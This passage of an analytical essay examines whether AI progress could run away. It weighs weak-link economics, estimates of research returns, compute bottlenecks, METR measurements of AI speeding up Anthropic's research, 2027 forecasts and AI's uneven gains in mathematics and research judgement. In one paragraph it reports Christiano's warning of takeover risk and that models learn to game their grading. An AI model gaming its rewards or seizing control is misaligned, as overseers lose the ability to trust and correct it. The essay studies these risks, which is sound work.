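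The 19% figure is very sensitive to σ. In the formula, if the tasks behind half of all costs become unlimited and everything else stays fixed, output is multiplied by 2^(σ/(1−σ)). An elasticity of 0.2 gives 1.19, which matches Jones's figure, but 0.5 gives a doubling and 0.8 gives a sixteenfold increase. The calculation also assumes that former office workers don't take up other work, which would add to the gain. The 19% therefore depends on these assumptions as well as on the theory of weak links.

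Jones and Tonetti give a better reason to take the theory seriously, which is that it plausibly explains the past. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than workers, by at least three percentage points a year, they estimate. They calculate that if American businesses had kept improving their existing machines but automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Weak links soon limit the gains from better machines for the same tasks, so most growth came from automating more tasks.

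If this is right, the date when a machine overtakes people at a task is a poor guide to when the economy will benefit. But the estimate has an unusual weakness, because Jones and Tonetti worked out which tasks firms had automated, and when, by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research. They call this a "heroic measurement". They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks at which human labour is most expensive. The slides for a January 2026 talk, *Past Automation and Future AI*, connect this assumption with Moravec's paradox, since these are the tasks at which people are least productive.

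### The last fifth

The same arithmetic that keeps the gains from automation small for a long time can make them jump at the end. Suppose that AI takes over another tenth of the job in the earlier example each year, always doing its share 100 times faster than a person.

| Year | Share of the job that AI does | Speed of the whole job | Gain during that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | |
| 2 | 20% | 1.2 | 12% |
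| 4 | 40% | 1.7 | 16% |
| 6 | 60% | 2.5 | 24% |
| 8 | 80% | 4.8 | 48% |
| 9 | 90% | 9.2 | 91% |
| 10 | 100% | 100 | 990% |

The pace of automation stays constant, but the last year brings more than a tenfold gain. As in Davidson's model, the last tasks matter most, because each hour of human work removed near the end is a much larger share of the work that remains. Extrapolating from the first six years would badly underestimate the tenth year.

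A surge this sharp depends on the last tasks being as easy to automate as the earlier ones, and Moravec's picture suggests that they won't be. If the final tenth took ten years to automate instead of one, the job would speed up by about 10% in the first of those years and double in speed in the last. That would still be a surge, but people could see it coming. If humans always had to do 1% of the job, the whole job could never run more than 100 times faster, however good the machines became.

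The surge also appears in models of the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti discuss an earlier paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which bottlenecks can hold growth down but it can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. In Jones and Tonetti's own simulations, automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the broad historical pattern, but incomes in the model become infinite in about 2060 if AI makes the whole economy develop like the computer industry. That explosion comes only when AI removes the last weak links.

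These dates could easily change, and Jones and Tonetti label them preliminary. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier version of the paper in which an explosion might be detectable only some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mostly because he thinks automation will happen sooner. People who agree about weak links can still disagree by decades about timing, because the model does not determine how soon AI will be able to do the hard tasks.

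### When computing becomes almost free

The economist John Quiggin saw a version of this problem in 2005, when he reviewed Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. His copy took six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for one by steamship, though anyone with an internet connection could download many books in minutes. He republished the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, after realising it already contained the analysis he wanted for the current debate about AI and growth.

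Quiggin's argument depends on how spending on computation changes when its price falls. Suppose the price falls by a factor of 100. If people then buy ten times as much, they spend a tenth of what they did before. If they buy 100 times as much, spending stays the same, and if they buy 1,000 times as much, it rises tenfold. In economists' terms, the elasticity of demand is ½ in the first case, 1 in the second and 1½ in the third.

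An industry's contribution to growth is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its rate of improvement. If computing were 4% of the economy and improved by 50% a year, it would add about two percentage points to annual growth. If its share fell to 0.4%, the same rate of improvement would add only 0.2 points. Kurzweil's curve could therefore continue for decades while computing added less to growth every year. Quiggin (2012) writes in *Singularity review repost* that computing would become an effectively free good and the rest of the economy would continue as usual.

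With an elasticity above 1, computing instead takes over more and more of the economy, and each part it takes over starts to improve at the pace of computers. Quiggin's example is communications, where he says productivity grew by 4% or 5% a year for decades and then by 70% a year from about 1990, once the industry went digital. Only an elasticity very close to 1 gives the steady growth of recent decades, which is why he calls the situation a knife-edge.

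A reader of Quiggin's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) objected that elasticity is a symptom, not a cause. If computers can take over practically everything, they will, and economists will then measure a high elasticity. This seems right, because demand for computation depends on what computers can do. We can't use an elasticity from the years of spreadsheets and web pages to predict how much computation people will want when machines can do research. Quiggin shows convincingly that cheap computing need not transform the economy, but he does not show whether AI will.

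Spending on AI chips has risen steeply since 2023, even though each dollar buys more computation. But buyers are paying for what they expect AI to earn, and they might be wrong. Quiggin (2026) returned to the subject on 29 November in *The singularity and the knife-edge*. He thought superintelligent agents, if they became a reality, would let AI take over the economy. Otherwise, AI would transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, but leave others largely unchanged, and investors would lose most of the money they had put into data centres. He found the second outcome a bit more plausible, but wrote that "no one can tell for sure".

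### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned this kind of thinking into a general view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so a "normal" technology can still have large effects. They object to treating AI as a separate species, an autonomous and potentially superintelligent being. They argue that organisations take much longer to adopt a technology than engineers take to invent it, and that the delay can last decades where mistakes are dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all.

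Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, keep the central claim that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in AI does. But they now put more weight on how capable AI may become. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to study how to measure it. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, so they don't infer from success on the first kind that success on the second will follow soon.

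Medicine is their main example. Some claim that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. Others reply that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept this reply but complain that the discussion usually ends there. They want to know whether trials could also become faster, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations, which Kurzweil expects to replace human trials altogether. They are founding a research organisation to study such bottlenecks.

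Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two groups. The first, which they say includes many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics, believes that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. The second treats existing professions and regulations as fixed and wants to fit the technology around them. Kapoor and colleagues think that institutions provide stability but badly need reform.

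This position is sensible, and more interesting than a flat prediction that change will be slow, but it is harder to test. It is compatible with AI transforming medicine slowly, because the bottlenecks held, or quickly, because governments reformed the trials. It yields a forecast only when combined with an estimate of how fast institutions can change under pressure, and the historical evidence on that is mixed. Regulators approved COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery, but many countries take more than a year to approve a new railway station.

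### An AI that can do any remote job

People who argue from weak links usually treat each task as if it needed its own machine. Those who expect much faster change reply that this won't hold for an AI that can do anything a person can do from home with a laptop. It could write the software, read the contract, run the video call and notice that a colleague had forgotten to order a part. Much of what slows an office down after it buys a clever program is work of this sort, such as checking results and moving them between systems. One general ability would remove nearly all of these weak links together, even though they look like dozens of separate problems.

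Such an AI could also work on the remaining obstacles by designing better robots, preparing applications to regulators, or talking an untrained person through a repair over the phone. Firms could use it without reorganising much, because they already know how to work with remote staff.

This is a good reply to the claim that AI will advance through office work one occupation at a time, but it's less convincing about the whole economy. On Jones's figures, cognitive labour is only half of what the economy uses. As with the 80% job, the remaining work limits the gain, so making half of all work instantaneous doubles output once. A doubling within a few years would be extremely fast, but growth would then slow down again unless machines also took over the physical half. Even if they did, land and raw materials would still be scarce.

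Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, put the economists' side well because they believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They grant that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth, since machines that replace workers stop labour from being a bottleneck. In practice, however, automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, including research, and firms would have to find buyers for the extra output. Consumers would also have to avoid shifting their spending towards things machines can't supply, such as services they want from a person. A wave of AI-driven cyberattacks could also prevent explosive growth. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a reasonable baseline. That would make people about twice as rich in fifteen years, which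 they call massive. They have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

Jones, who took leave from Stanford in June 2026 to work for Anthropic, also expects something between an explosion and business as usual. He thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. He points out that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks, because improving a chain requires strengthening every link, while breaking any one of them destroys it. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone break into the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI has done much for the construction industry.

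The economists' argument is also mostly about GDP, while Vinge's Singularity is about minds. A shortage of hairdressers and builders would hold down economic growth without delaying superhuman AI. Building such an AI takes chips, electricity, experiments and research, far fewer inputs than feeding and housing everybody, and AI already does a growing share of the research. Any weak links would have to be among those four inputs.

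## Can AI research speed itself up enough for a runaway?

AI already does some of the research that improves AI, and forecasters disagree about what will happen as it does more. Kurzweil expects computing to keep improving along much the same curve before and after machines take over the work. Yudkowsky expects an explosion that could last hours, weeks or at most a couple of years. Christiano and Davidson also expect explosive progress, but only after a period in which partly automated research visibly speeds things up. Economists who study weak links expect the steps that AI can't speed up to hold back everything else.

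A runaway in software alone requires the returns to research, r, to be above 1, so that each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last. It also requires AI researchers to be able to keep making progress without a matching increase in computing power for experiments, because software can change in days while a chip factory takes years to build.

### Estimates of r

Economists usually estimate r from a formula for how research produces ideas. With A for software efficiency and E for research effort, it is, in convenient units:

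dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here λ measures how much faster progress goes when more research happens at once, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r = λ/β. If efficiency and effort have both grown exponentially for some time, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, r would be 1.5.

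Li and colleagues took their illustrative r of 1.386 from Chan and colleagues, who argue that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion and whose central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. This estimate of λ is odd, because a λ of 1.40 means that doubling research effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord notes that λ is normally at most 1, since researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. Capping λ at 1 and leaving β unchanged would lower r to 0.99, just short of a runaway.

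However, growth data let us estimate r, the ratio of the two numbers, much more precisely than either number alone. A lower λ would therefore probably come with a lower β and leave r about the same. The equations would still go to infinity later, in about 23 months instead of 16.7 if λ is 1 and r is unchanged.

Other estimates cover a wider range. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They relied mostly on records of how much new algorithms had reduced the computation needed for the same result, compared with the growth of research inputs. They thought that full automation would probably compress more than three years of progress into one, with about a one in five chance of compressing more than ten. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier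 found r above 1 for some kinds of software, such as image recognition, but below 1 for the chess program Stockfish, and nobody knows which of these is the best guide to general AI.

All these estimates depend on how researchers measure research effort, E. Over the years in question, AI companies hired many more people and bought far more computing power for experiments. Suppose efficiency doubled three times while the number of researchers doubled twice and computing power doubled four times. If E counts only researchers, r is 1.5. If E also includes computing power, and it contributed as much as people did, then E doubled three times and r is only 1.

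### How far chips would hold software back

Computing power matters again once AI replaces the researchers. With a fixed stock of chips, better software gives a company more AI researchers but no more computing power for their experiments. If labour and computing power contribute equally to research, only the labour half can grow, so a runaway needs r above 2. More generally, a runaway needs αr > 1, where α is labour's share of research effort.

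A fixed share assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, σ, is exactly 1. If σ is higher, extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power by designing smaller and cleverer experiments. If it is lower, they end up waiting for results.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline version, σ was about 2.6, which would let labour replace most of the computing power. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, σ came out close to zero, which would make computing power a strict limit. Ten years of data from four companies is too little to choose between the two estimates. Which one is right depends on whether results from small models still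 hold in large ones.

Companies are also still buying more computing power each quarter, about 2.5 times as much as a year earlier. In Ord's formulation, AI labour is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so new chips add AI researchers as well as experiments. If AI does all the research and αr is below 1, software efficiency in this simple model eventually grows r/(1 − αr) times as fast as computing power. The table uses r = 1.386 and treats it as the combined return to labour and computing power.

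| AI labour's share of research effort (α) | With a fixed stock of chips | With computing power growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Progress slows down | Software doubles every 6.6 months |
| 0.25 | Progress slows down | Software doubles every 4.3 months |
| 0.5 | Progress slows down | Software doubles every 2 months |
| 0.75 | Runaway | Runaway |

The top row also describes long-run growth if σ is below 1, because computing power is then the only input that still matters. In the third row, hardware prevents a runaway, but software still becomes about 60 times as efficient every year. So a shortage of chips could rule out a runaway in the mathematical sense without making the takeoff slow.

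Spending on chips must eventually stop rising. If performance per dollar still improved by 49% a year, the two-month doubling time would lengthen to about four and a half months. For a while, companies can find extra computing power for research. They can move chips over from serving customers, though only once, and newer chips are especially good at running agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and expects that growth to slow.

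### Longer tasks

Nobody has measured r for a fully automated research team, because none exists, but researchers can measure how much of the work AI already does. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. The best public models had reached 27 hours on tasks whose answers can be checked.

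Growth with a constant doubling time is steady exponential growth, however short that time is, but the trend has steepened. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the pace between 2019 and 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year, and it is now more than three. This is one clear acceleration, and a runaway would require more.

A forecast by Cotra, who works at METR, also shows how uncertain the individual numbers are. In January 2026 she guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A few weeks later METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a new model from Anthropic, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. But the range for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had often guessed how long they would take people. The November estimate of 27 hours, on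 a new and harder set of tasks, is close to her original guess.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The blogger could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to better people. If it had, that would affect the doubling time too.

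OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks what the company's own researchers delegate to agents. In October the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models. By mid-August, OpenAI had also measured 3.1 working days of agent activity for every human working day. Li and colleagues point out that such figures measure how busy the agents are, not effective research effort or r.

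### From finished tasks to faster progress

An agent that succeeds 46% of the time removes less than 46% of the work, because someone has to write its instructions and check its results. Suppose a researcher hands over 100 tasks of three hours each, spends half an hour on each one writing instructions and checking the result, and then does the 54 failures by hand. The total is 212 hours instead of 300, so the work goes 1.4 times as fast. If instructions and checking take an hour and a half per task, the total is 312 hours, which is longer than the work would have taken without the agent.

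METR found something like the second case in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 16 programmers did 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

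The AI in that trial is long out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is a reason to distrust surveys of how much AI helps. The trial became hard to repeat because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions other methods, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

A newer study design compares two AI models, so no participant has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. They were randomly assigned to use either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from changing the model alone. The pilot covered only one task, and its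 objective score made it unusually well suited to AI.

Even a real speed-up on tasks can fail to speed up research, for the same reason that a tool a hundred times faster made a whole job only 4.8 times faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In an analysis that others at METR dispute, Thomas Kwa reasons that if engineers spent half their time coding, and their other work always grew in proportion to the code, then instant coding could at most double their output. An eightfold rise means that the other work didn't grow in proportion. One possibility is that faster coding lets teams test many more ideas, while good ideas turn up about as often as before.

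The most direct attempt to measure the pace of progress itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

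| Measurement | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. They also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

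The 80% figure matters most for a runaway, but it is a judgement. Developers have also learned to train models with rewards for correct answers, which would speed up progress on checkable tasks even if people did all the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where this training works best. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's text and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how the effect of this training was separated from that of AI's help with research.

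According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. In a confidential version of its report, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just under a doubling, and the company thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

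### The forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, took METR's assessment as a reason to shorten its forecasts sharply. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a single year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, roughly equal to 80% of a 90% speed-up, and that this is five months ahead of the scenario. Until recently, progress had been behind the scenario. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75%.

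They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Several methods lead to similar dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
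|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The methods' agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because most of them draw on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model used in the last method gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Keeping only the runs that match that speed-up selects the most explosive settings of a model whose forecast had just failed, even though the model's structure may be at fault. The group has looked for an explanation but has not settled on one. The dates are later if the runs must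 also show only a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. He had once predicted that world output would first double over four years. A takeover that soon would leave almost no time for this, though it would still be compatible with continuous progress.

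Davidson, whose model of 2023 gave a median takeoff of three years, drew a more cautious conclusion. In Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, he separates the question of how soon AI will automate AI research from the question of whether progress will then keep accelerating. METR's findings changed his mind a great deal about the first and only moderately about the second. He divides the loop into three links:

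1. More capable models do more research work. This link turned out much stronger than he had thought.
2. More research work produces more total research effort, even without more computers. A twofold speed-up with no bottleneck rules out the strictest limits that some economists have proposed, but computing power could still become a limit later. It would do so if many of the best algorithms only work, or only appear, at larger scales.
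3. More research effort produces more capable models. This link looks slightly stronger than before.

Davidson thinks the outcome "could go either way". His caution is justified, because his evidence on the second link rests on METR's guess that AI caused most of the speed-up. If better training methods caused it, nobody has yet tested whether extra labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips. But even without a runaway, he expects that automating AI research would double or triple the pace of progress, and he doesn't think people are ready for that either.

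*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Ramez Naam, an author and investor, thinks AI handles much shorter tasks in real use than METR's chart suggests. Using data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, he estimates that the tasks AI completes 80% of the time take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Naam thinks the gap has roughly tripled since June.

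If he is right, we can't forecast automated research from the time-horizon chart alone. The AI Futures Project had already moved away from doing so. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows what horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on its researchers' own tasks in seven months, so Naam's figures don't show that real-world ability has stalled.

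A more basic doubt is whether AI can choose what to work on. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal adds that the best model's work was nevertheless "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. In the feedback model, AI does all the research, so the model does not apply as long as people have to pick the research directions.

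### Telling a runaway from steady growth

After the pace of progress doubles at one company, it could stay at the new rate because AI's boost to researchers is large but limited, or it could keep rising because each new model increases the boost. Li and colleagues showed that these two cases can look alike for a long time, even to an observer with perfect records, so the most useful evidence is a repeated measurement of the pace. If METR found in a year that Anthropic's progress was still about twice the old rate, that would favour steady growth. If it found three or four times the old rate, and a still higher rate the year after, that would favour a runaway, provided the company's computing power had not started to grow faster too.

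Companies could test the bottleneck directly by giving some research teams twice as many AI agents and the same chips for experiments, and giving others twice the chips and the same number of agents. If the extra agents helped far more than the extra chips, α would be close to 1 and hardware would do little to slow a runaway. If the two helped equally, α would be one half, and a runaway on a fixed stock of chips would still need r above 2. If the teams with more agents mostly waited for experiments to finish, chip supply would limit how fast research could go.

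The time between generations of models also matters. If it stays constant and each generation improves on the last by about the same factor, growth is exponential. If that factor kept rising while the interval stayed constant, the result would be a runaway in practice. A shrinking interval would be a more dangerous sign, because it would also leave people less time to examine each model before it helped build the next.

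Benchmarks will become less useful for judging whether AI is speeding up its own research. Anthropic's models are approaching the top scores on many of the tests in its index, and progress near the top of a test looks slower than it is. Outsiders would then depend even more on companies' internal records, such as how much of each generation's improvement came from AI's own ideas. These are the records that companies have the strongest commercial reasons to keep secret.

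## Do capabilities and their effects arrive together or domain by domain?

Even if AI speeds up its own development, the gains could stay mostly in programming and mathematics. Human affairs would be transformed suddenly only if AI improved at almost everything at about the same time and the effects followed soon afterwards. AI could outdo people at every task and still change little for years because few organisations had adapted to it. It could also master only one field and transform that field within months.

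### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has changed more abruptly than any other field. Leading AI models struggled with arithmetic in 2023 and nearly matched the world's best secondary-school students in competitions in 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a decades-old guess about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

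*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the best measure of what followed. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were solved in the six months to early December. The previous record for a whole year was four, and fewer than 32 were solved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. The recent rate is at least 68 times the average over those years. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, solved the most famous problem on the list, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

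Counts of newly solved problems can mislead because they may include old solutions. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", but in some cases people had only rediscovered a solution that was years old. This is much less likely for the hundred most-discussed problems in mathematics, because a solution to one of those would be hard to overlook. AI also did more than refute conjectures with counterexamples, which made up a fifth of its results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

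A large part of the jump came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined them that same week in *On mass-produced math* (2026). Each result took an average of about three hours of the computing that ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscribers use, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000. This helps explain why the change was so abrupt. A mathematician who becomes good enough to solve such problems might solve a few in a career, whereas a company can set a program to work on thousands at once. The number of solved problems can therefore leap even if the program's ability has risen smoothly.

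The same release also shows how uneven AI is within mathematics. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, and the model made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. Leech and colleagues report that it fully solved 63% of those, which is about 6% of the problems posed.

One of the papers proved part of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the centre line of a strip, and the paper proved that none lie in the outer quarter of the strip. The mathematician Frank Calegari called this an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". A different company produced the full proof 45 days later. So progress passed through an intermediate level here, although mathematicians had little time to learn from it.

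They also had little warning. In Epoch AI's interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, published by early March, the mathematician Daniel Litt expected AI to settle only mildly interesting conjectures within a year.

### Games, experiments and paid work

Scores rose just as steeply on ARC-AGI-3, a very different kind of test in which players must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test, the best AI model scored 0.50%, according to R&D World, although people could solve every game. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that a new model scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in an OpenAI setup that preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. With OpenAI's setup, the model used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The difference between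 the two scores shows that a jump on a test can depend on the software around a model as well as on the model itself.

AI has also overtaken experts at designing experiments in AI research, at least when someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests this by having a model plan an experiment, which a separate coding agent runs, and then use the result to decide what to try next. Every model uses the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill don't affect the scores. A model that reaches a human expert's score with half the computation counts as twice as good as the expert. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as good as the best human attempt on each of eight tasks (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This matters for a runaway because better-designed experiments get more out of a fixed supply of chips.

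Sherburn's results also show that progress can look sudden or gradual depending on the measure. Measured by computation saved, the best models' ability doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. Measured by final scores, performance kept doubling about every 14.6 months, with no break. These findings can both be right, because if the last few points towards an expert's score take an enormous number of experiments, a model that gets slightly better results can save a great deal of computation. The change would then seem gradual to someone judging the finished research but abrupt to someone paying for the chips.

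AI has progressed more slowly at paid office work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The best agent succeeded at 2.5% of projects when the test came out and at 15.8% by mid-2026, partly because of better software around the models. Another increase by the same factor would bring the score to almost 100%, though progress usually slows near the top of a scale.

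For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its own index of AI capabilities. By then, AI had solved dozens of problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve.

### Choosing what to work on

Moll and Imas, Kapoor and others who expect slower change can point to research judgement, where AI's results have been much weaker. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and then score the proposals again. They used the scores that the researchers felt most confident about to build a test of 92 pairs of proposals, in which a model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred. Baig and colleagues estimated that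 another researcher would agree with 77% of these preferences, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%.

In November Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and one scored below it. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the results don't establish that judgement is getting worse. But there is no sign of the improvement seen in mathematics over the same months.

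Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, but in only 60% of all 92 pairs. It must therefore have got about four of the other 18 right, where both proposals answered the same question, which is below chance. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that this happens because models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers the question it was given. If so, better training might correct the problem fairly quickly, and they think future models could close the gap.

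The human standard is also unreliable. Estimated agreement among researchers was only 53% before the discussions. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers seemed to have spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model had used very little computation and no web search, so neither judgment was carefully considered.

One experiment in political science shows the contrast between designing a study and choosing its subject. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders then compared the proposals blind with summaries of well-known papers by the political economist Jim Snyder. They preferred GPT-4's research designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, and models did little better for almost two years. From January 2026, nearly every new model from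 OpenAI and Anthropic beat him. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and methods have improved since, which gives the models an advantage. However, the older models were compared with the same papers and lost, so the newer models' improvement is real.

The graders still found the AI's questions less valuable than Snyder's. But the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better, and Hall and Myers wonder whether "quality" means anything definite here. If experts can't agree on quality, a test can't easily show that AI has overtaken them.

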